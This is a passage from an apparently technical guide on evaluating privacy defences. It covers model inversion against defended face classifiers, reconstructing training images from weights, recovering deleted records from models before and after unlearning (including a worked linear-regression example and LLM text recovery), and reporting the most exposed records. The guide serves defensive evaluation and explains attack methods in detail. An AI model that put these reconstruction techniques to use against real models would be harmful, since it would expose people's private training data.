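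The adapted attacks also recovered more from the undefended model, so the defences still gave some protection. On FaceScrub, the gap between the undefended and defended models shrank from 72 to 28 percentage points for NegLS and from 42 to 10 for Trap-MID, but only from 67 to 51 for TL-DMI. Leaving out AT-AT, NegLS had the lowest score of the eight defences under the standard attack but only the fifth lowest under the strongest one. A developer choosing by the standard test would have picked NegLS over TL-DMI, RoLSS-SSF, MID and RoLSS, which all leaked less under the strongest attack.

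On CelebA, by contrast, the stronger attack made NegLS look better. Leakage with NegLS rose only from 0.340 to 0.359, while leakage from the undefended model rose from 0.459 to 0.695. MID leaked more than the undefended model (0.781 against 0.695), although it also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 84.5 to 80.2 percent. RoLSS and RoLSS-SSF leaked very little, but their classifiers were only 54 and 43 percent accurate. On DenseNet-169, leakage with NegLS rose from 0.208 to 0.839 on FaceScrub and from 0.528 to 0.611 on CelebA.

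The two changes do not strengthen every attack. Smith and colleagues also applied them to IF-GMI, which adjusts the generator's internal features as well as z. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, the changes weakened IF-GMI against ten of the 13 models. Against the undefended model, the attack's accuracy fell from 0.976 to 0.908 with smoothed labels and to 0.781 with ordinary cross-entropy. Against NegLS, however, it rose from 0.087 to 0.532. Against BiDO and MIDRE, the unmodified IF-GMI reached 0.935 and 0.774, higher than any version of PPA.

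### How a defence can spoil the search and leave the information

The adapted attacks used only the weights and generator that the standard attack also had, so whatever they recovered from models defended with NegLS and Trap-MID was available to that attack too.

Some defences create dips in the loss where a search gets stuck before it finds a good face. PPA adjusts z with Adam, an optimiser that changes each number by at most roughly the learning rate per step. The standard attack can therefore change a number in z by up to about 0.15 in its first 30 steps, after which the steps get smaller. The adapted attack can change it by up to about 1 in its first 20 steps, which may move the search past a dip that traps the standard attack.

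Smith and colleagues also plotted the gradients that the standard attack receives at the image. For NegLS on FaceScrub, the gradients traced the eyes, nose and mouth, although the attack succeeded only 10.5 percent of the time. For Trap-MID, they were sparse and showed much less of the face, yet the adapted attack succeeded 87.3 percent of the time. An evaluator can't judge a defence by inspecting the gradients from one failed attack, because an attack with a different loss may reach images where the gradients are more useful.

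Even careful designers can miss such weaknesses. The original evaluation of NegLS included attacks with a higher learning rate and attacks with cross-entropy, but none with both. The original evaluation of MIDRE included an attack designed around the erased regions, but taking account of them did not help the attack. The changes to PPA, which are not specific to MIDRE, raised MIDRE's leakage on FaceScrub from 0.456 to 0.704. An evaluation therefore needs ordinary attack tuning even if it includes an attack aimed at the defence's central idea.

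### Does protection come from losing robustness?

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) proposes a different explanation for why MID, BiDO and TL-DMI protect training data. Classifiers use both features that people can see, such as the shape of a nose, and faint patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a viewer. Researchers call the faint patterns non-robust features because a model that relies on them is easy to fool with tiny changes to its input. Such a model also gives an attacker fewer visible features from which to reconstruct a face. According to Torp and colleagues, the three defences work because they unintentionally shift models towards non-robust features, not because they reduce the information about the training data.

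Their evidence against the older explanation comes from three experiments on FaceScrub. They first measured HSIC, the measure of dependence that BiDO is supposed to reduce. TL-DMI cut attack accuracy from 0.882 to 0.190 but left HSIC almost unchanged, and BiDO with its usual settings slightly increased HSIC. With other settings, BiDO reduced HSIC after the first block from 71.7 to 2.2, but attack accuracy was still 0.815. This is a weaker counterexample than TL-DMI because HSIC after the last block stayed at 71.8, so dependence close to the output could still play a role.

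In another experiment, they shuffled the labels, which forced the model to memorise every image. The model reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the training data, but the attack failed, with a FaceNet distance of 1.249 compared with 0.768 for normal labels. This is limited evidence that memorised images are safe from reconstruction, because each shuffled class contains photographs of many different people and so has no common face for model inversion to recover. An attack that targets individual photographs might still succeed.

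They also deleted 97.8 percent of the pixels before training. The attack still reached 0.592, close to the 0.634 for an undefended model of similar accuracy. The remaining pixels were evidently enough to identify people, and the generator could supply the rest of a plausible face. The experiment shows that removing most of an image does not protect a person's identity, though it does not show that the attack recovered the deleted pixels.

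To test their explanation, Torp and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an adversary may change each pixel by up to ε. They fitted a statistical model that predicts attack accuracy from ordinary accuracy and from robust accuracy at three values of ε. The statistical model fitted 18 classifiers closely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 is a perfect fit. But four predictors can fit 18 cases closely by chance. Torp and colleagues also reported that defences which suppress the attack's gradients, such as NegLS and Trap-MID, did not follow the pattern.

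They then ran a causal test with AT-AT (anti-adversarial training). For each training image, AT-AT picks a wrong label, finds a tiny alteration that makes the model predict it, and trains the model to accept that prediction. The training objective is

L(x, y) + λ · min over δ: L(x + δ, y′),

where y is the true label, y′ the wrong one and δ the alteration. This rewards the faint patterns in δ over the visible face. Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 classifiers and randomly chose half of them for AT-AT. Average attack accuracy was 84 percent without it and 6.5 percent with it.

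The experiment shows that AT-AT causes the standard attack to fail. It is weaker evidence that non-robust features explain the failure, because AT-AT may also disturb the search, as NegLS does. The adapted attacks of Smith and colleagues help test this possibility, and they did no better than the standard attack against AT-AT on FaceScrub. However, neither study included an attack designed specifically for AT-AT. For example, an attacker could train a robust copy of the classifier on the original's outputs for public photographs, then invert the copy.

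AT-AT also makes the classifier extremely fragile. On FaceScrub, it classified 94.1 percent of ordinary images correctly, but only 11.9 percent when an adversary could change each pixel by 0.00001, about 1/400 of one brightness level in a normal image file. Torp and colleagues present this as a trade-off that developers can tune.

### How well robustness predicts leakage elsewhere

Smith and colleagues tested the relationship on 32 models not used in the original fit, including ones trained with NegLS, Trap-MID, MixUp or adversarial training. The published formula predicted their leakage poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.317. The researchers then refitted the formula on 16 models with the older defences or none, and tested it on the same 32 models using different measures of leakage.

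| Attack | Evaluator model | Pseudo-R² on held-out models | Typical error in attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.598 | 0.281 |
| Strongest of three | Standard | 0.655 | 0.205 |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.701 | 0.164 |
| Strongest of three | Adversarially trained | 0.740 | 0.156 |

Better measurement therefore explains part of the earlier mismatch, and the relationship seems to hold beyond the original three defences. But predictions that are typically off by 16 percentage points are too inaccurate to replace running an attack. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, for example, TL-DMI and Trap-MID had almost the same robustness. Both had a robust accuracy of zero at ε = 0.0005, and at ε = 0.00001 TL-DMI had 83.6 percent and Trap-MID had 85.6 percent. However, the strongest attack reached 0.459 on TL-DMI and 0.873 on Trap-MID.

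A developer can use robust accuracy as a warning sign. If tests of a defence show little leakage but the model is as robust as an undefended one, the attack may have failed only because its search was too weak. The evidence for this comes only from image classifiers, mostly for faces, and concerns attacks that recover a recognisable likeness of a class. It is still unclear whether robustness also predicts the recovery of individual records.

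### Recovering records from the weights

Another kind of attack reconstructs individual training images from the weights alone, without an image generator. Haim and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended it to models trained with weight decay, one of the most common forms of regularisation. Weight decay adds a penalty on large parameters, so the training objective becomes

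Σ ℓᵢ + (β/2)‖θ‖²,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on record i, θ the parameters and β the strength of the penalty. Developers use it against overfitting, so one might expect it to reduce leakage too.

The algebra suggests the opposite. When training has converged, the gradient of the objective is zero. Writing Φ(xᵢ) for the model's output on record xᵢ, ∇Φ(xᵢ) for the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters, and ℓᵢ′ for the rate at which the loss changes with the output, this means

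Σ ℓᵢ′ ∇Φ(xᵢ) + βθ = 0, so θ = −(1/β) Σ ℓᵢ′ ∇Φ(xᵢ).

The finished weights are thus a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training record. An attacker who has θ can search for records xᵢ and factors λᵢ that minimise

‖θ − Σ λᵢ ∇Φ(xᵢ)‖².

In the simplest case, the model is linear and its output is the sum of each input value times its weight, so ∇Φ(x) is x itself. If the developer trains it on the single record (0.2, 0.8), the weights might be (0.5, 2.0), which is the record multiplied by 2.5. With two records, the weights hold only a weighted sum of both, and the attacker can't separate them.

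More complex networks can reveal individual records. In *Data Reconstruction: Identifiability and Optimization with Sample Splitting*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. With powers of one or two, the attack's equations reveal only combined quantities. They prove that with a power of three or more, the equations determine the individual records that matter for the decision boundary, if the network is wide enough and the records meet certain conditions. For colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels and a power of three, the theorem as stated needs about 4.7 million neurons. The result shows that exact recovery is possible in principle, but it is little evidence about the networks that people use.

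### Whether weight decay lowers or raises exposure

Without weight decay, a similar equation holds only in the limit of very long training, and only the records closest to the decision boundary contribute. Haim and colleagues' attack worked only when the first layer started with unusually small weights. Buzaglo and colleagues found that the attack failed on fully connected networks with standard starting weights and no weight decay, but succeeded once they added weight decay. For some values of β, the attack recovered far more images from the networks with weight decay than from those with small starting weights. Weight decay also made the attack work on a small convolutional network, where the earlier version had not worked.

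Weight decay increased the number of images near the decision boundary, while the error on test data hardly changed. A developer who tunes weight decay (β) by accuracy would therefore not notice the added exposure. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024), test accuracy rose with weight decay up to about 0.1 and fell from about 0.3, so a developer going by accuracy alone could choose from a wide range of values. Only certain values of β increased the leakage.

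These results come from small experiments, in which most of the networks were trained on no more than 500 images, for a million passes through the data. With ten training images, the attack recovered all of them from a wide enough network, but with 500 images in two classes it recovered at most 8 percent. It recovered a few dozen from a much wider network trained on 5,000 images. Buzaglo and colleagues counted an image as recovered if its SSIM exceeded 0.4. They also used the true images to choose which of the attack's many outputs to average, so the counts reflect what the weights contain rather than what an attacker could pick out.

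Refael and colleagues conclude that longer training makes networks less vulnerable to reconstruction, which seems to contradict these findings. However, the two studies assume different attackers. Buzaglo and colleagues let the attacker know the range of possible pixel values, which rules out many false solutions. Refael and colleagues analysed an attacker without this knowledge, for whom false solutions can lie further from the real training data as the network converges. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows the range of pixel values, so an evaluation should assume that the attacker does too.

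Refael and colleagues also suggest hiding that range by adding a secret constant to every pixel before training. When they shifted the pixels by 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it failed. They do not claim that this is a secure defence, because the model itself may reveal the shift. Everyone who runs the model also has to apply the same shift to new images, so a developer who publishes a usable model usually has to publish the shift with it.

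A better search improves reconstructions, as it does in model inversion. When the attack of Shen and colleagues gets stuck, it splits a candidate image into two slightly different ones and continues from both. This improved 21 of the 25 images they examined most closely on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026), reconstructions of 100 training records also became more accurate as the network became wider.

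### Variations that every test should include

The table lists the variations that these experiments support. The evaluator should run all of them on both the defended model and an undefended one, and report the strongest result for each model.

| What to vary | Minimum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and learning rate | Three losses, each with the default rate, ten times that rate and values in between | Testing the two changes separately missed the weakness of NegLS |
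| Attack | PPA and IF-GMI | IF-GMI was stronger against BiDO and MIDRE |
| Knowledge of the defence | One attack built for this defence, in addition to the generic changes | The attack built for MIDRE failed, but the generic changes worked |
| Data and architecture | Two datasets and two architectures | NegLS leaked far more on FaceScrub than on CelebA |
| Strength of regularisation | Several values, including zero | Only some values of weight decay increased leakage |
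| What the attacker looks for | A likeness of the class and individual records | A model can resist model inversion and still hold single images in its weights |

The last row matters to the six hospitals if they publish their pneumonia classifier. Each of its classes contains X-rays of many patients, so model inversion would at best produce an image of a typical healthy or diseased lung. An attack that tries to recover individual X-rays from the weights is the more relevant test.

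Before reporting low leakage, the evaluator should also run the earlier check for a failed search, which compares the attack's result with the true record. In model inversion, the generator may be unable to reproduce a real photograph of the target exactly, so the comparison should use the latent vector whose image is closest to such a photograph.

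## Testing unlearning algorithms

Developers apply unlearning to a finished model, so an attacker may still have a copy from before the deletion. An evaluator therefore has to answer three questions:

1. Does the updated model alone still reveal the deleted record?
2. Does the change from the old version to the new one reveal it?
3. Does the deletion expose records that remain in the training data?

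Most standard tests examine only the updated model. Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *How Secure Is Forgetting?*, list the usual measures. One is the forgetting rate,

1 − (accuracy on the deleted records after unlearning) / (accuracy on them before).

Unlearning can be measured by the forgetting rate, by the model's distance from one retrained without the deleted records, and by whether membership inference can still identify those records as training data. A high forgetting rate is not always good. Suppose the old model classified every deleted record correctly, and the retrained model classifies 90 percent of them correctly. The retrained model's forgetting rate is 0.1, because it misclassifies 10 percent of the records. An algorithm that makes the model misclassify every deleted record scores 1.0, but such unusual mistakes could show an attacker which records the developer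 deleted.

*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) defines two attacks that use the versions of a model from before and after a deletion. In deletion inference, the attacker receives two records and must identify which one the developer deleted. In deletion reconstruction, the attacker has no candidates and tries to recover all or part of the deleted record. Both attacks can succeed even if the developer retrains the model perfectly without that record. For example, if a model reveals the sum of its training records, and the sum falls from 20 to 15 after a deletion, the deleted record was 5. Gao and colleagues also recovered complete deleted sentences from simple language models that predict each word from the one or two before it.

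### Recovering a deleted record from linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of features x by computing xᵀβ, a sum of the features weighted by the parameters β. Training chooses β to minimise the total squared error Σ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)². At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)β = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The matrix in brackets is the Gram matrix of the data. Write G for the Gram matrix of the remaining records, b for the sum of yᵢxᵢ over those records, and (x, y) for the deleted record. The old and new parameters then satisfy

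(G + xxᵀ)β_old = b + yx and Gβ_new = b.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

G(β_old − β_new) = (y − xᵀβ_old)x.

The bracket on the right is a single number, the old model's error on the deleted record. The deleted x is therefore proportional to G times the difference between the old and new parameters.

Suppose each record has one measured value and a constant 1 for the model's intercept. The five remaining records have the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The squared values sum to 10, the squared constants sum to 5, and the cross terms cancel, so G = diag(10, 5). If the parameters differ by (0.2, 0.2), multiplying that difference by G gives (10 × 0.2, 5 × 0.2) = (2, 1), and the deleted record must be proportional to this vector.

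Because of the intercept, every record ends in 1, so the last entry of the product is the old model's error. The attacker divides the product by this entry and obtains the record (2, 1), which means that the deleted value was 2. If the error had been three times as large, the product would have been (6, 3), and dividing by 3 would have given the same record. The attacker can also recover y by adding the error to the old model's prediction. With β_old = (0.2, 0.2), the prediction is 0.6 and the error is 1, so y = 1.6.

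Without an intercept or another known feature, the attacker learns only the direction of the deleted record. If the old model predicted that record perfectly, the parameters don't change and nothing leaks. If the developer deletes several records in one update, the product is a sum of those records, each weighted by the old model's error on it. An attacker who submitted all but one of the deletion requests can subtract the known records to isolate the remaining one.

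The attacker also needs G, which depends on private data. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, estimate it from public records with the same distribution. An error of a constant factor in the estimate doesn't matter, because dividing by the last entry removes it. They write the equation with the Gram matrix of all the data, including the deleted record, which keeps the direction the same but makes the factor in front of x the new model's error.

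### Why exact retraining does not prevent the attack

Bertran and colleagues split each dataset into a private half for training and a public half for the attacker. They deleted one private record at a time, retraining the model from scratch each time. They compared the attack with simply guessing either the average public record or the public record whose prediction changed most after retraining.

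On census income data from three US states, the attack on linear regression recovered the deleted records almost perfectly, even though the attacker ignored the term that the developer's penalty on large parameters adds to G. The attack also worked almost perfectly when the model first transformed the features with known random functions.

Other models have no exact formula for the change, so Bertran and colleagues approximated retraining by one step of Newton's method. Multiplying the parameter difference by the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, again estimated from public data, gives roughly the gradient of the deleted record, and the attacker can then apply gradient inversion. For logistic regression, the attack recovered many income records closely but not perfectly. For support vector machines (another simple classifier) with the random transformations, it did about as well as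 picking the public record with the largest change. The attack also recovered recognisable photographs from simple CIFAR-10 classifiers that were only 40 to 50 percent accurate.

Membership inference against the same income models was about as accurate as random guessing. That attack used only one version of each model, while the reconstruction attack used two. A developer who tested one version with membership inference would have concluded that these models were safe, although a single deletion could reveal a person's whole record.

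These results are close to a worst case. Linear regression normally has one best solution, so the deleted record accounts for the entire difference between the versions. When a developer retrains a deep network, random starting weights and random data order also change the parameters.

### Unlearning inversion in deep networks

*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this randomness matters. In its scenario, a developer uploads a classifier to a hosting company and later replaces it with an unlearned version. The company has the weights of both versions but knows neither the unlearning method nor the distribution of the training data. Customers can only send queries, before and after the update.

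The company treats the difference between the two sets of weights as an estimate of the deleted record's gradient and applies gradient matching. Hu and colleagues assumed that the company knows the record's label, but got similar results when it had to search for the label too. They trained image classifiers on 80 percent of the data, fine-tuned them on the rest and deleted one image.

The attack recovered recognisable objects when the developer unlearned with a single gradient step, but it mostly failed when the developer retrained the model, except with training sets of 4 to 16 images. Single-step unlearning is especially easy to attack because the weights change by almost exactly the gradient that the attacker wants. The attack's success is therefore weaker evidence about methods that take many steps or also train on the remaining data, although the filter in *WARP* helps the attacker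 against these methods. Deleting 128 images at once made recovery much harder, but a few reconstructions still showed recognisable objects.

*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) separates what the change reveals from what the old model already revealed by comparing the attack of Hu and colleagues with one that used only the old model. On chest X-rays, access to both versions of the model reduced the mean squared error from 0.208 to 0.064. The improvements were similar on face images and small photographs.

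In federated learning, a participant who deletes data sends the server an unlearning update, so the server may not need to compare models. *DRAUN* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs deleted data from such updates without knowing which unlearning algorithm the participant used.

Hu and colleagues also tested three defences against the single-step attack on CIFAR-10. The developer clipped the unlearning gradient and added noise, pruned the smallest weights of the new model, or fine-tuned it on 100 additional images. The table shows some of the results. A higher perceptual distance (LPIPS) means a worse reconstruction, and they treated 0.5 as the point where images become too blurred to recognise. The last column gives each model's accuracy as a percentage of the undefended unlearned model's.

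| Defence | Setting | LPIPS | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | Noise 0.001 | 0.45 | 99% |
| Clipping and noise | Noise 0.005 | 0.49 | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | Noise 0.007 | 0.47 | 86% |
| Pruning | 70% of weights | 0.45 | 96% |
| Pruning | 90% of weights | 0.56 | 59% |
| Fine-tuning | Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.43 | 104% |
| Fine-tuning | Learning rate 0.005 | 0.56 | 106% |
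| Fine-tuning | Learning rate 0.01 | 0.57 | 71% |

Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.005 passed the threshold and made the model more accurate, perhaps because it repaired damage from the unlearning step. This contradicts Hu and colleagues' conclusion that all three defences sacrifice too much accuracy, though the conclusion is true of pruning, and noise never reached the threshold. A fairer measure of the accuracy lost would have compared each defended model with a retrained one. Hu and colleagues also did not adapt the attack to the defences, so fine-tuning may not protect against an attacker who filters out the changes caused by the additional images.

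### Inferring which class the developer deleted

A customer who can only send queries may still learn the label of the deleted data. In Hu and colleagues' attack, the customer constructs inputs that the old model assigns to each class with almost complete confidence. After the update, the customer sends the same inputs again and picks the class whose confidence fell most.

They tested this on a classifier with ten classes and about 50 training images per class, deleting data from each class in turn. When they deleted a whole class, the attack identified it in all ten cases after single-step unlearning and in nine after retraining. When they deleted only a tenth of a class, about five images, the attack identified the class in nine cases after single-step unlearning and in three after retraining, compared with one in ten on average for guessing.

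In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers rarely have the old version of a model, because developers overwrite it. Their attacks therefore try to identify deleted classes from the new version alone. One attack uses model inversion to search for the input that the model most confidently assigns to each class. That confidence is lower for classes the model has forgotten. Another attack compares the weights of the model's final layer with those of auxiliary models that the attacker trains.

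The tests covered five unlearning methods, including retraining, on four image datasets. Model inversion with access to the weights had a success rate above 80 percent on every dataset. However, this rate counts correct judgements over all ten classes. An attacker who always answers that the developer deleted nothing would score 90 percent when one class is missing and 70 percent when three are, so a rate of 80 percent is not evidence of leakage when one class is missing. Comparing weights gave more convincing results, with rates close to 100 percent in most tests on two of the datasets. An evaluator should report separately how many deleted classes the attack found and how many other classes it wrongly named as deleted.

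How serious label leakage is depends on what a class represents. Shafi K. P. and colleagues point out that each person is a class in a face-recognition model, so the label can reveal who asked to be forgotten. In a pneumonia classifier, the label would reveal only whether the deleted X-ray showed pneumonia.

### How deletions can expose the remaining records

People who ask for deletion may accept some risk to their own data, but the people whose data remains have not agreed to any. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* begins with a simple example in which a system publishes the median of the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which is 5. Alice, who contributed the 9, then deletes it. When the number of values is even, the system publishes the lower of the middle two, so the new median is 3, and Alice has learned another person's value by deleting her own.

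The median reveals somebody's value even without deletions, so a leak could be due to the median rather than the deletion. Cohen and colleagues therefore constructed a task that a system can perform privately once, but not repeat privately after every deletion. The dataset contains ordinary records and some blank records that the attacker controls. A fixed list of questions about how many ordinary records have certain properties is divided into batches. The system must give approximate answers to one batch, which is determined by the number of blank records.

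A single batch is small enough for the system to hide the individual records with noise and still answer accurately. The attacker then deletes blank records until the system has to answer the next batch, and repeats this until it has answers to the whole list. From these answers, it can calculate almost all the ordinary records. The number of blank records must grow with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly, so the attack can work even if the attacker controls only a tiny share of the data.

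Perfect retraining can't prevent this, because any system that answers accurately after each deletion gives the attacker the same information. The task is artificial, so we can learn little from the proof about how often deletions from an ordinary classifier expose other people. But it shows that a definition of unlearning isn't enough to protect the remaining records if perfect retraining satisfies it.

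Cohen and colleagues also give a more natural example, in which they grouped numbers into two clusters and published the average of each. An attacker who controlled some of the numbers deleted them one by one and saw the new averages after each deletion. Deleting a large number lowers the average of the upper cluster, which can move a number near the boundary from the lower cluster to the upper one. If the lower cluster goes from four numbers with an average of 3 to three with an average of 2, the number that left is 4 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 6. In simulations, the attacker could usually work out the cluster sizes from the averages and recovered several numbers this way.

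Their replacement definition, undeleted-safe, requires that the later outputs reveal nothing about the remaining records that an attacker could not work out from the first output and the values of the deleted records. A system is safe for up to k deletions if a simulator, a program that receives only that information, can produce a sequence of outputs that nobody can distinguish from the real one. Stricter versions cover attackers who choose the next deletion after seeing earlier outputs, or who decide during the attack which records to take over.

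An exact sum satisfies the definition. If the first sum was 20 and Alice deletes a 5, the simulator can subtract to get the new sum, 15. The median doesn't satisfy it, because the simulator can't calculate the next value down, which is 3. By design, the definition doesn't cover the risks from what the first output reveals or what happens to the deleted records. The exact sum passes even though it completely exposes Alice's value, so an undeleted-safe system still needs a test of the change between versions.

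*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) builds on this work, noting that perfect retraining determines the outputs without limiting what they reveal. It therefore combines two guarantees: the answers correctly follow the surviving data, and the whole sequence of outputs reveals little about any individual.

Experiments on ordinary models have mostly measured membership inference. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that remaining records become easier to identify as training data after unlearning. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), a user requests a deletion and compares the model before and after, which gives them a significant advantage in identifying remaining records. Both results show that deletion can expose other people, but not that an attacker can reconstruct their data.

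### Whether language models still reveal unlearned text

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured separately what a language model reveals before and after some of its training text is deleted. They fine-tuned two models, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without a tenth of the text. The attacker knew the beginning of each deleted passage and tried to reproduce the rest. When the attacker had both versions of a model, it used the differences between their predictions to guide its guesses. The table gives the share of passages it completed without error.

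| Deleted text | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

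Retraining worked almost perfectly when judged by the new version alone, but an attacker with both versions recovered more than one with only the old version, so the deletion itself leaked information. For Llama 2 on news articles, the deletion added only 5.4 percentage points to the 38.4 percent that an attacker could already recover from the old version. In that case, keeping the old version away from attackers would have prevented far more leakage than any change to the unlearning method. For Phi-1.5 on biology papers, the deletion added more than an attacker could recover from the old version alone.

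A developer can't always keep the old version of a model away from attackers. Anyone who has downloaded published weights can keep them, and Wu and colleagues note that someone who can only query a model may have saved its earlier predictions. When they added ten times as much unrelated text during retraining as they had deleted, recovery fell only slightly. They also tried strong noise, which removed most of the advantage of having both versions but left the model barely better than before fine-tuning.

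Approximate unlearning can leak much more than retraining. *TRACE* reports that its attack was far less effective against exact retraining, although the attack still reconstructed a few passages exactly. To measure how much the change in the model contributed, *TRACE* ran the same search using only the old model's scores to rank the candidates. On the benchmark where the full attack had recovered at least 90 percent of the deleted samples from Llama 2 7B, this version recovered 7.5 to 28.75 percent. This version still used the list of tokens whose representations had changed, so an attacker with only the old model would probably recover even less.

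The attack still worked when the developer stored the new model's weights at lower precision. In a test on a smaller model, exact recovery fell from 76 to 55 percent when the attacker could see only token probabilities, not the weights. Pruning 99 percent of each unlearning gradient barely reduced the leakage and largely undid the unlearning. Noise reduced the similarity between reconstructed and deleted text (ROUGE-L) from 0.88 to 0.41, even against an attack adapted to it, but also made the model forget less. Further fine-tuning helped only partly.

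Other studies examine the updated model alone and find that common tests overstate how much it has forgotten. Many tests check only the model's most likely answer. *Leak@k* (2025) samples k answers and measures the probability that at least one reveals the deleted information. In almost all settings, leakage rose sharply as more answers were sampled. The study also proposes an unlearning method that repeatedly adds the most revealing answers to the text to be forgotten. This method reduced leakage to almost zero on one benchmark, even with 128 answers.

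Scores based on matching words can also hide leakage. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes models that rephrase a deleted fact instead of forgetting it. The answer then shares few words with the original, so the test counts the fact as forgotten. It recommends using another language model to judge the meaning. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that a model can pass standard tests and still reveal deleted information when asked in a different way. Evaluators should vary the questions, sample many answers and judge them by meaning.

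The evaluator has to ask a retrained model the same questions, because a model that never saw a fact may guess it in one of 128 attempts. Relearning tests, which measure how quickly a model recovers what it was meant to forget, need the same comparison. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), images of a deleted class still formed a cluster in the features of unlearned image classifiers, and a handful of example images restored the models' original accuracy on that class. If a retrained model learned the class equally fast from the same images, the unlearned models' fast recovery would not be evidence of leftover information.

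### A test plan

The evaluator needs the old model, the unlearned model and several models retrained without the deleted records. Each question requires a different attacker and comparison.

| Question | What the attacker has | Comparison | Evidence of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the new version alone reveal the deleted record? | The new version | The same attack on the retrained models | More of the record recovered than from the retrained models |
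| Does the change between versions reveal it? | Both versions | The same attacker with only the old version | More of the record recovered with both versions |
| Does deletion expose the remaining records? | Every version and all deleted records | The same attacker with only the first version and the deleted records | More of the remaining records recovered with the later versions |

The comparison in the last row is a practical substitute for the simulator in Cohen and colleagues' definition. A simulator has to work against every attacker, so passing this test does not prove that a system is undeleted-safe.

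To test the change between versions, the evaluator should start by deleting a single record, because deleting more at once makes reconstruction harder. The attack should use the best available estimate of the record's gradient. For simple models, this is the parameter difference multiplied by the Gram matrix or the matrix of second derivatives. Estimating it for deep networks requires filtering out changes that come from the remaining data. The evaluator should then run the same attack on the old model paired with each retrained model. If the attack also succeeds there, a more exact unlearning algorithm will not solve the problem, and the developer has to restrict access to the versions or limit what they reveal, for example with differential privacy.

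To test the remaining records, the evaluator gives the attacker a small share of the training data and lets the attacker choose the order of deletions. The attacker should see every new version before choosing the next deletion, because the attack on clusters needs several versions. The evaluator should measure reconstruction and membership inference separately, since existing experiments have mostly tested only membership inference.

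Suppose the six hospitals have published their pneumonia classifier, and they publish a second version after one patient withdraws consent and her X-ray is deleted. Anyone who downloaded the first version can compare the two, so the hospitals have to test whether an attacker can reconstruct a single deleted X-ray from the change between versions. They could instead wait until 50 patients have withdrawn and publish one update for all of them. But if one hospital submits 49 of those requests, it knows 49 of the deleted X-rays and can try to remove their contribution from the change. The test should therefore include an attacker who knows every deleted X-ray except one.

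## Measuring the most exposed records

Whether an attacker can reconstruct a deleted X-ray may depend on which X-ray the evaluator deletes. Attacks often recover a few records far better than the rest. Suppose an attack recovers 10 of 10,000 records with an error of 0.01 and the other 9,990 with an error of 0.30. The average error is

(10 × 0.01 + 9,990 × 0.30) / 10,000 ≈ 0.2997.

If the defence had protected everyone, the average error would have been 0.3000. The median doesn't reveal the exposed records either, and even the best-recovered 1 percent of records includes 90 with an error of 0.30.

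An evaluator should therefore report the maximum leakage (here the lowest error, 0.01), the upper quantiles of leakage down to the top 0.1 percent or less, and the share of records recovered to within a stated error (here 10 records, or 0.1 percent, with an error below 0.05). The lowest of 10,000 errors will be fairly low by luck alone, so the evaluator should report the same figures for the prior-only baseline. The evaluator should also attack the best-recovered records again on newly trained models. A record that the attack recovers in 19 of 20 training runs is exposed, but one recovered in a single run may have been recovered by chance.

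*A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) applies this kind of scoring to model inversion by giving each training record its own reconstruction distance. Most training records matched no reconstruction, and those that did usually had simpler features. An average over all records would not have shown which ones the owner needs to protect.

### A defence that exposes one person and passes the test

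Aerni and colleagues provide the best evidence for measuring individual records, but all of their experiments test membership inference, so their percentages are not reconstruction rates.

In such a test, the true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attack identifies as such, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it mistakes for training data. Many recent evaluations fix the false-positive rate at a low value, such as 0.1 percent, so that only confident identifications count, but they still pool all the records when calculating these rates.

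Aerni and colleagues show the flaw in averaging over all records with a deliberately absurd defence, "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 otherwise, which exposes that person completely and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test with 25,000 training records, the leak adds only 1/25,000, or 0.004 percentage points, to the true-positive rate. Adding more protected records shrinks this increase and makes the defence look better.

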